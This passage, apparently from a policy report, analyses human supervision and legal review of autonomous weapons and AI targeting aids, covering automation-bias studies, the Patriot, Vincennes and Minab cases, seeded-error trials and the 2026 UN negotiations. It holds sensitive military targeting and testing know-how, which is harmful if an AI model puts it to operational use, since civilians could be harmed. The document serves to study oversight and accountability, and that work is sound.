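Attacks can overlap without starting together. The operator is busy with the first attack until the eighth second, and can then stop a later attack in time only if it began at least 7 seconds after the first. If attacks start at random, one every 30 seconds on average, about a fifth of them will begin less than 7 seconds after the previous one.

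The budget also uses average times, but actual times vary. If the total averages 9 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, and the times follow a normal curve, the operator will be too late for about 31% of single attacks. The operator would need a window of about 12.3 seconds to be in time for 95% of them.

Designers can give operators more time to judge each attack by using a longer-range sensor or programming the weapon to leave at least 7 seconds between attacks. Either change would probably help more than training, which can reduce the time operators need only by a limited amount.

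### What reviewers catch and what they reject

When a person must approve each attack, a slow decision delays the attack instead of letting it through, but the person can still approve a wrong target. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. Reviewers who catch half of the errors still approve 50 wrong targets, while reviewers who catch a tenth approve 90.

Reviewers also reject some of the 900 correct targets, and a trial that counts only the errors they catch will miss this.

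| Review | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Catches a tenth of errors, rejects 1% of correct targets | 90 | 891 | 9.2% |
| Catches half of errors, rejects 5% of correct targets | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| Catches nine-tenths of errors, rejects 30% of correct targets | 10 | 630 | 1.6% |
| Rejects half of everything by tossing a coin | 50 | 450 | 10% |

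Flipping the coin catches as many errors as the second-best reviewers do, but the targets approved this way are as likely to be wrong as those in the original set. A requirement therefore needs two figures, one for errors caught and one for correct targets rejected. The right balance depends on the mission, as it does for the software's own threshold.

As with any safeguard, multiplying the two error rates works only if reviewers do as well on the software's mistakes as on ordinary pictures. If the software and the reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time, multiplication predicts 10 wrong approvals in 1,000 proposals. The correct rule is:

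P(both wrong) = P(software wrong) × P(reviewer wrong, given that the software is wrong)

The second factor can be much larger than 10% when the reviewer looks at the same picture as the software. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors come from pictures that would fool most people, such as a good decoy or a bus half hidden by a wall, and reviewers catch a tenth of those. The other 40 are easy to see, and reviewers catch nine-tenths of them. Reviewers then stop 42 errors and miss 58, nearly six times the 10 predicted by multiplication.

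Adding a second reviewer with the same picture and the same skill would only reduce the 58 to about 49. A second source of information, such as another sensor or a recent photograph from a different angle, would probably reduce it much more. But even several sources can agree and be wrong, as Ramos found in Afghanistan.

### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers distinguish two forms of automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite fault, rejecting good advice because it comes from software, is called algorithm aversion.

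Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice pictures, they judged ten test pictures with some features hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds for each. After each answer, an adviser usually recommended an answer, and the participant could switch. The experimenters randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether they called it extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

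People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to see its limits.

The advice was often right, so switching to follow it isn't always bias. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The result is a useful warning about crews who have had one short course on AI, but the percentages shouldn't be used in calculations about trained operators.

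In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier test who were of similar age and had attended university. Across all the easier trials with an AI adviser, including those where the advice was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice, the statistical model predicted that the cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

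The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is doubtful because the trials seem to include rounds in which the software agreed with the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to reject. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44% of rounds, so about 520 easier rounds should have included advice, close to the 516 trials the study counts. Kahn and colleagues do caution that people may decline to switch because they are confident in their own answer rather than because they distrust the software.

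Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues count the cadets' response as good calibration, but the description was unrelated to accuracy in the experiment because both kinds of adviser were right or wrong at random. Trusting an adviser more because it is described as tested helps only if the description is true.

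The study has other limits. The cadets were volunteers who earned a few bonus points, and they judged one aircraft at a time, without fatigue or danger, so the results are a weak guide to error rates in a real headquarters. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets also scored 77% during practice, against the public's 52%, though the statistical analysis adjusts for this. The study is fair evidence that officers in training differ from civilians of the same age, but it can't show which part of their education made the difference.

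Wrong advice was also unusually common in both experiments. It should be rarer in service, which may make it harder to catch. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more errors from automation bias when software was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a related effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). People missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

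Research on professionals is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews about 13 experiments and notes that many of those with clear automation bias used paid online workers or tasks that participants never did in real life. Three studies that gave experts their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of the bias, and all four studies that found none had also used experts on suitable tasks. Automation bias may therefore be less of a problem for experienced analysts with time to think than laboratory figures suggest, but these findings are less reassuring for a crew with ten seconds to decide.

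A programme can't predict from this evidence what its own crews will do. The two aircraft experiments couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after an adviser made a recommendation.

### The Patriot losses and the Vincennes

Official inquiries into two wartime disasters show that the crews failed in opposite ways. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and then a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 during a gunfight with Iranian boats, killing all 290 people on board.

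The table draws on the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the board of inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), and on Rear Admiral William Fogarty's 1988 investigation of the Vincennes for the US military.

| | Patriot and the Tornado | Vincennes and Flight 655 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, because its criteria were too broad. The aircraft's identification equipment gave no reply, probably after a power failure | The ship's Aegis combat system worked as designed and recorded the airliner correctly as climbing |
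| Display and information | The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace | The large screens didn't show altitude, so the crew had to read it from small displays and work out the trend themselves |
| Training | The crew had practised against generic threats, not at spotting false alarms | Crew members under stress fitted the data to the attack they expected |
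| Doctrine | The rules let the crew fire in self-defence without enough protection for a misclassified friendly aircraft | After a missile killed 37 sailors on the frigate Stark in 1987, commanders stressed a captain's duty to defend the ship |

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, six times as long as the operator has in the time budget, but they had no independent source to check the software against. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew had little reason to wait because they believed a missile was coming.

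The American Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005) reports that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. The Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, which never came. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile once in 10,000 sorties (a hypothetical rate), it would have raised about four false alarms in a war with nine real attacks. The board also found that operators had learned to trust the software. Horowitz and Kahn likewise trace the losses to an error in an automated aid and say that a habit of using automatic settings made it worse.

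On the Vincennes, people in the control room called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, while the recorded data showed it climbing through about 12,000 feet. An operator also reported a military identification code, which had probably come from another aircraft at the airport Flight 655 had just left. The captain had under four minutes to decide after he first regarded the aircraft as a threat. Fogarty called the crew's error "scenario fulfillment", meaning that they unconsciously distorted the evidence to match what they expected.

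In Fogarty's account of the Vincennes, Aegis had the airliner's correct altitude and code, but the crew had to put them together, and it isn't clear that anyone knowingly overruled the system. Kahn and colleagues go further and treat the case as algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its answer. If the crew misread the display rather than distrusted it, a better display might fix the problem.

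A trial of operators needs some scenarios in which the software is wrong and others in which it is right but the crew's briefing suggests otherwise. Instructions to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but they would not have saved Flight 655, because the software was right in that case.

### Targeting aids under load

Targeting aids seldom impose a ten-second limit, but they can produce more proposals than people have time to check. The main published figures on the Pentagon's Maven come from Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, which Bloomberg published in 2024. Analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. A targeting officer told Manson that he could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour,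 or one every two minutes, without it.

The accuracy figures are more than two years old, so they may not reflect the current software. They also omit how often either the analysts or Maven mistook something else for a tank. Still, a reviewer who relied on Maven in those conditions would have been relying on software that performed worse than human analysts.

Maven is appealing because it reduces the staff needed for targeting. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 people. Most people in the 2003 cell were presumably not checking each other's targets, but some of their work would have exposed errors by accident. Programme managers who cut staff should find out which checks were lost.

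Israel's Lavender software has become the standard example of review under pressure, though the facts are in dispute. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), in +972 Magazine, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants and that a sample check had found it right about 90% of the time. They also said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

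The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the account of reviews lasting only seconds was probably wrong, and that the outcome reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

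If the officers' figures were right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked, though that isn't a count of people attacked. Reviewing each person for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours in total, while ten minutes each would take more than 6,000. The military's denial doesn't establish how long reviewers took, since they could have skipped the independent examination even if the rules required it. Logs of the time spent on each target and of how many proposals analysts rejected could settle the question, but neither side has published any.

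Reports from the 2026 Iran war also need careful reading, because identifying a target and hitting it are separate steps. Segye Ilbo's *AI 무기 전장 확산 속 국제 규범 ‘난항’…11월 후속 논의*, a South Korean newspaper article relaying the Washington Post, says American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were hit in the same period. Neither report shows that these were the same targets.

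A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a review, because planners had prepared at least some targets before the war and many people worked in parallel. The speed of preparation is better evidence of pressure. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that much of the work of drawing up target lists took several minutes with Maven, compared with hours in past conflicts.

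### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of that war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Within days, Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, that American investigators thought US forces were probably responsible but had not reached a final conclusion. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) covers the formal investigation that followed, led by a general from outside Central Command, which ran the war.

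The Pentagon doesn't seem to have released the findings. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to wait until after the elections, though the investigation was officially still under way. Most of what the public knows about the inquiry therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, and the published report may differ from their accounts.

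According to the Los Angeles Times, whose account comes from officials directly involved, analysts had identified the site as a Revolutionary Guard compound years before any software proposed it as a target. Satellite pictures show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and that there were play markings on the ground by 2018. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The old classification stayed in the main database and went into Maven with the other potential targets, and Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day.

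The officials said that some staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an interest in saying so, but no public information contradicts its claim about the software. According to the officials, people had misclassified the school before its record was in Maven.

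If they are right about what the staff expected, this was an error of omission, which the aircraft experiments couldn't measure. In that case, people took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked. Maven's accuracy at recognising tanks would have been irrelevant, and so would a rule that a person must approve each target, because people did approve this one.

Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. The officials couldn't say whether a review would have caught the mistake. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The evidence so far supports a finding that several human checks around a software system failed, but not the claim that AI chose the school.

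Since the strike, according to a person familiar with the work, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already caught some anomalies. This should help with cases like Minab. But if analysts start to treat the absence of a flag as clearance, the function could also encourage the habit the officials described, so testers should measure how often it misses a stale record.

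### Running a supervision trial

The main tool for testing supervision is the seeded error, a mistake that testers plant among genuine proposals to see whether the crew stops it. Airport security does this routinely, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. In a trial of a weapon or targeting aid, the exercise controllers must guarantee that no planted error can reach a live weapon.

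Planted errors have to be as rare and as convincing as real ones. If half of the proposals are wrong, the crew will check everything, and the test will overstate how well they supervise the system. The planted errors should also come from the software's own mistakes. The navy's recognition software made none in its trials, so testers would have to produce some, for example by lowering its threshold in a simulator until it started to flag trawlers. Those mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones it would make at its normal setting. For a system like Maven, testers should also plant faults in the records behind the picture it displays, such as an out-of-date entry for a building that has become a clinic. The crew passes only if someone notices the problem without being prompted.

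Workload matters as much. A trial in which a rested operator watches one drone for twenty minutes shows little about how that operator would perform at the end of a night shift, with radio calls coming in and several alerts on the screen. Ramos gave his mistaken order twenty hours into a firefight. Testers should plant some errors late in the shift, some during two simultaneous attacks, and some just after a long run of correct proposals.

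Links need testing when they degrade as well as when they fail completely. A frozen picture can be worse than a blank one, because the operator may keep relying on it after the scene has changed. If the delay were 4 seconds instead of 1, the total in the time budget would rise from 9 seconds to 12, which is 2 seconds more than the window allows. Testers can freeze or delay the video without warning and record how long the operator takes to notice.

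The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems lists failure to account for automation bias as a risk of machine learning. It advises programmes to build test instruments into the system and to identify any human-in-the-loop simulators as early as possible. To test supervision, the instruments should record when the alert appeared, when the operator gave a command and when the weapon responded, because a stop that comes too late is a failure even if the operator's judgment was good.

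A set of pass marks for the drone near the port might look like this:

| Test | Measure | Example pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Planted wrong targets at a realistic rate | Share that the operator refuses | At least 90%, at 95% confidence |
| Correct targets | Share that the operator wrongly refuses | No more than 10% |
| Frozen or delayed picture | Share of attacks that the operator or the drone breaks off | At least 90%, at 95% confidence |
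| Correct data that contradict the briefing | Share of crews that follow the data | At least 90%, at 95% confidence |

The sample-size calculation for reliability trials also applies to operators. To show with 95% confidence that operators stop at least 90% of wrong targets, testers need them to catch all of 29 planted errors, or 45 of 46. If one proposal in ten is wrong, 29 errors take 290 proposals, or about five hours at one a minute. If one in a hundred is wrong, they take 2,900 proposals and about 48 hours. One crew can't supply all the evidence, because a very good crew's results wouldn't show how other crews would perform. Spreading the errors over many ordinary crews costs more, but it tests whether typical operators can supervise the system.

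The test result is then used to revise the conditions of use. Suppose operators stop 27 of 30 planted errors. That is 90%, the figure the navy assumed, but the lower limit at 95% confidence is only about 76%. If the software has a 1% error rate and the accepted average is 0.02 unintended engagements per mission, using this lower limit reduces the number of civilian craft the drone may meet per mission from 20 to 8.

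The navy could give the operator a second camera, slow the drone down or choose a quieter channel, and then repeat the trial with new errors. More training might also help, but the navy would need a retest to find out. If no test supports a figure for the operator, the navy should assume the operator will stop nothing, and the limit near the port falls to two vessels, the same as with nobody watching.

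## Reviewing legality, and the international rules under negotiation

The hypothetical navy now has separate error rates for its software and its operators. Before it fields the drone, a lawyer has to decide whether a weapon with those error rates is lawful.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with about 175 parties, requires this legal review. Under Article 36, from which the British campaign group takes its name, any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty covers imported weapons and begins at the study stage.

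The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Even so, the Pentagon has required its own legal reviews since 1974, and its lawyers ask much the same questions. They review a weapon before a service acquires it, and also give a preliminary opinion if the weapon needs senior review.

| Reviewer's question | Evidence that helps to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does a treaty ban this kind of weapon, as one bans blinding lasers? | The design and the intended use |
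| Would it cause needless suffering? | Warhead trials and medical data |
| Can its users direct it at a specific military objective? | Detection and false-positive rates for each setting, and how often the weapon hits what it aims at |
| Can they limit its effects as the law requires? | Blast measurements, and trials of the time limit, area limit and shut-off, including with the link cut |

Autonomy mostly affects the last two questions. Both concern the weapon's normal, expected use, because almost any weapon can be misused. The reviewer therefore needs the draft conditions of use as well as the test report.

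### A weapon with a known false-positive rate

The navy's trials showed, with 95% confidence, that the drone's false-positive rate is below 1% both in open water and off the port. The table uses the 1% limit and assumes that the drone finds 95% of missile boats, that two are present each time, and that an operator in the channel stops nine in ten mistakes and approves every correct target.

| | Cleared sea area, 2 civilian vessels | Off the port for two hours, 300 civilian craft, nobody approving shots | Channel, 20 civilian craft, a person approving each shot |
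|---|---|---|---|
| Expected attacks on missile boats | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Expected attacks on civilian craft | 0.02 | 3 | 0.02 |
| Share of attacks that hit missile boats | 99% | 39% | 99% |

A reviewer could easily find that the navy can direct the drone at a military objective in the cleared area. Near the port, the software and its error rate are the same, but most attacks would hit fishing boats and ferries, so the reviewer should probably find that the navy can't do so there. It would be sensible to approve the drone for the cleared area and ban attacks near the port unless a person approves each one.

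The law doesn't specify where the line falls between 39% and 99%. Judges considered a weapon's measured error in one war crimes case. In May 1995, Croatian Serb forces fired Orkan rockets with cluster warheads at Zagreb. In its 2007 judgment against their leader, Milan Martić, the Yugoslavia tribunal noted that a rocket fired from the limit of its range could land about a kilometre from its aim point, and found that it couldn't hit specific targets from that far away. The judges didn't state how large an error would have been acceptable. Firing the same rocket at troops in open country might well have been lawful.

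A fixed number would also fit badly with the rules that bind the commander later. An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm a commander expects is excessive compared with the military advantage, so the harm the law tolerates depends on how much the target matters. Commanders must also do everything feasible to verify a target and must choose, among the means available, those that spare civilians. The drone might therefore be lawful when nothing else can reach the boats, and unlawful when a crewed aircraft could safely identify them first. (Lawyers disagree about whether misidentified people belong in the calculation of excessive harm at all. The usual victim in that calculation is somebody near a real target, whereas the trawler's crew would be the target.)

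An average error rate can also hide what a reviewer most needs to know, which is the types of object the software misidentifies. If one craft in a hundred is a hospital boat and the software flags every hospital boat as a target but nothing else, its false-positive rate is 1%. A navy that knew this and fielded the drone anyway would be sending it to attack boats that the law specially protects. Reviewers should therefore ask for the errors sorted by type of object.

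Without a pass mark, legal reviewers have as much discretion as the officials in a senior review. States seldom publish these reviews, so outsiders can't tell how strict the legal reviewers were.

### When the software changes after the review

A legal review covers the weapon as it was when the lawyer reviewed it. Retraining the recognition software, or just lowering its reporting threshold, can make the review outdated.

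If the navy reviewed every update from scratch, the process would be slow and would often end in rejecting acceptable versions. Suppose each new version has to pass the navy's original trial, with no false alarm in 299 encounters. A version whose true rate of false alarms is 0.5%, half the permitted limit, would pass only 22% of the time. With monthly retraining, the navy would reject most such versions, and the trials would take 3,588 encounters a year.

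Comparing the old and new versions' labels on recorded encounters, as testers do after compressing a model, takes less work. This finds new mistakes on those scenes, provided the developer hasn't trained on the recordings. The original review could set limits in advance, and only updates that exceed them would need to go back to the lawyer for approval. That seems workable for small corrections, but less so when the developer moves the model to a new sensor or theatre.

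Diplomats in the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), which has met in Geneva, have tried to write a rule for this. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from December 2025, asks states to review modifications that have "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. It also asks them to ensure that a weapon can't significantly modify its own mission parameters without a person's involvement, including by learning as it operates. The group's chair later preferred the word "material" to terms such as "substantially", which he found unhelpfully ambiguous, but it is hard to see how a tester would measure either.

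### Targeting aids that may not count as weapons

Article 36 of the Protocol covers new means and methods of warfare as well as weapons. A state can argue that targeting aids need no legal review because they aren't weapons, just as they arguably fall outside the Pentagon's directive. But a headquarters that approves 80 targets an hour on the advice of software has arguably adopted a new method of warfare, even if all its missiles are old. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that Article 36 can apply to decision-support software for similar reasons.

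The argument against legal review of targeting aids is partly practical, since maps, radios and spreadsheets also shape attacks and no state wants its lawyers to review them all. One workable test is to require review when a tool's wrong output could lead to an attack on the wrong object without anyone independently checking that output. Some maps would also need review under this test, as would the old record of the Minab school, but the test would at least cover targeting software.

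The GGE on LAWS draft, under negotiation in Geneva, doesn't fill this gap. It describes a system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. Maven falls outside this description because it proposes targets and leaves the engagement to people. The navy's drone in the channel might also fall outside it, because a person approves each shot, unless the drone's ability to attack on its own is enough for the description to cover it.

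### How few states conduct reviews

Sweden set up its review body in 1974, before the Protocol existed. Its members include lawyers and military, medical and technical experts, which helps when the evidence consists of error rates. In Britain, military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre in Shrivenham review each weapon at successive stages of its procurement. In the United States, lawyers in each military service carry out the reviews, and they now have ten days to review a counter-drone system.

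These countries are unusual in having a formal review procedure. Estimates from the past decade, including work by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, put the number of states known to have one below 20, out of some 175 that have accepted the duty. The true number may be higher, because the Protocol doesn't require states to announce their reviews and some may conduct them informally. Many others buy their weapons abroad and presumably rely on the seller's legal review. But that review covers the use the seller expects, and a buyer without access to the test data can't redo it for the conditions in which it plans to use the weapon. SIPRI researchers presented a report on procurement at the Geneva talks in March 2026. The event notice from UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office, describes procurement as the phase in which states specify the human role, review legality and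 carry out assurance.

### The draft rules before and after September 2026

The experts work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a new rule. From 2024 to 2026 the experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on "elements of an instrument", a text that might or might not become law.

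On 26 September 2026 the Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had removed safeguards from that text at the end of the last session. The Post relied on three people familiar with the closed talks and on documents it had reviewed, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, an account of the story by the Indian news agency IANS. The two delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising the text after the cameras were off and campaigners had left. They removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a duty to consider ethics, and a provision for people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Neither government answered the Post's questions.

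The records support the first claim well. The December 2025 draft used neither "predictable" nor "reliable", but the July 2026 draft required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". It also added traceability and explainability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, describes the July draft paragraph by paragraph in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

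On Thursday 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a revision. He acknowledged that some delegations didn't accept these terms as agreed legal language, but he kept them and added clarification, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Armenia thanked him for retaining the safeguards on reliability. The terms had been deleted by the time the session ended in the early hours of Saturday, about a day and a half later, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

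| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report adopted in September 2026, as Human Rights Watch describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability and reliability | Neither word, though it bans use when nobody can anticipate and limit the effects (the July draft added both words) | References removed |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human control and judgment still needed to comply with the law |
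| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | References removed |
| Body of law | International law, in particular the laws of war | Only the laws of war |

The evidence also supports the attribution to the United States and Russia fairly well. Human Rights Watch names both among the states that insisted on changes. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported for Reuters on the final day that their opposition had put agreement in doubt. Austria later complained that "a few delegations" had brought last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. But the two states didn't make every cut that night. The chair had already removed a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that can't be used lawfully.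 He did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he thought "should" would weaken existing duties.

The claim about human review is harder to confirm. Human Rights Watch doesn't list it among the deletions. The nearest clause in the December draft has a human assess legal obligations, in particular the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, but doesn't require anyone to check each target. The chair sent the paragraphs on the human role to an informal evening session on the Thursday, so a change out of public view is plausible. For now, the claim rests on the Post's sources and documents. The versions to compare are CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1, its revision of 3 September and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, all listed by UNODA.

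The deletions matter less for testing than the headlines implied, because the text is not legally binding and had contained the deleted clause for only a few months. According to the transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch presented the final report a week later and described measures for reducing risk across a weapon's life and a requirement that people be able to understand its use and expected effects. The loss of "design and development" may be more serious, because engineers decide most of what determines a weapon's error rate long before anyone uses it.

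The American position is odd because the deleted clauses resemble the Pentagon's own directive, as the Post pointed out, according to Segye Ilbo. Washington may object less to reliable weapons than to an international text about them. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the paper that the United States prefers voluntary guidelines when it wants to keep a military lead.

### What the November conference decided

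The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the report. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, Khaama Press reports. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the proposal did not win consensus.

Early on 21 November, the parties instead adopted a two-year mandate for government experts to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a legally binding instrument "is still open; it's not closed", according to Anews. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, announced a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal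 consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Both had reason to present the result favourably, but neither claimed that the parties had agreed to negotiate a treaty.

Accounts differ on who blocked more than that. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian, says Russia led the opposition and stalled from the first day, while American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept. It also lists Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, but describes European and NATO states in general as supporting or open to a new protocol, so their positions remain uncertain.

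Votes in the UN General Assembly show much wider support, because resolutions there need only a majority and aren't binding. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. A year later 166 states voted for another, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed it, as Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* notes. The United States and Israel joined the opponents in 2025. In October 2026, according to the ICRC's statement after the conference, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. About sixty of those states evidently didn't press for binding rules in Geneva a month later.

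### Bans, restrictions or the law as it stands

The seven sponsors and the campaigners want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate such a treaty. Austria argued in September that leaving each state to interpret existing law would lead to inconsistent rules, and that another round of discussion would not resolve what ten years of discussion had left unsettled.

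The ICRC's proposal is more specific. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict well enough, and any that are triggered by a person's presence or have a target profile that represents people. The remaining weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, because other objects can go back to being civilian. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a day. The bus is a lawful target while the soldiers are aboard, but a weapon could strike it after they have got off.

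The navy's drone would pass both tests because it targets missile boats. A drone that searches for infantry would fail however accurately it recognised uniforms. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon wouldn't seriously risk hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and it worries that police forces and armed groups would acquire the same weapons. This objection is partly about reliability, and better software could in principle weaken that part, but it wouldn't address the concern about who else gets the weapons.

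Russia's delegation told the preparatory meeting that the laws of war already apply in full, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepts human control but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Türkiye similarly said, in a separate United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard, shouldn't mean constant direct control, and shouldn't lead to a binding instrument.

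This view deserves more credit than campaigners usually give it. Existing law already forbids a weapon that can't be aimed at a military objective, and in the worked example it was enough to keep the unsupervised drone away from the port. The weak point is enforcement, because if fewer than 20 states are known to review their weapons, the existing rules may be adequate but rarely applied before weapons are fielded. The December draft said only that states "should" conduct reviews in addition to their legal obligations, which is strange because most states already have a duty to conduct them. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, asked the experts to delete that phrase and make the measures binding.

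### Could reliability be a legal duty?

The same convention contains a numerical reliability rule. Its 1996 protocol on mines requires at least 90% of activated anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance to self-destruct within 30 days. With a back-up that deactivates the mine, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Showing that mines meet the second limit at 95% confidence requires testing 2,995 of them without a failure, which a manufacturer can do. A timer in a mine also works much the same way in any country.

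That precedent would suit the drone's shut-off. A treaty could require the drone to end its mission at least 999 times in 1,000 when the link is cut, and an engineer could test that. A similar limit would work badly for recognition, because a drone with a false-positive rate of 1% or less would comply both off the port and in the open sea.

The July draft required weapons to be "adequately" reliable but set no numerical threshold. In another United Nations transcript, Singapore observed that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text required. A better measure might be the one the navy used for its drone, the expected number of unintended engagements per mission. The treaty would still have to set a limit or let each state choose its own, and a state could choose a high one.

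Someone would also have to do the measuring, and under the mines protocol each state vouches for its own products. Foreign inspectors would be more credible, but they would need the software, the labelled test images and the record of failures. No major power is likely to share these, because they would show an enemy which camouflage works. The December draft encouraged only a voluntary exchange of practices, with exceptions for national security and commercial secrets. Even a full inspection would cover only one version of the software, which a unit could replace the next day.

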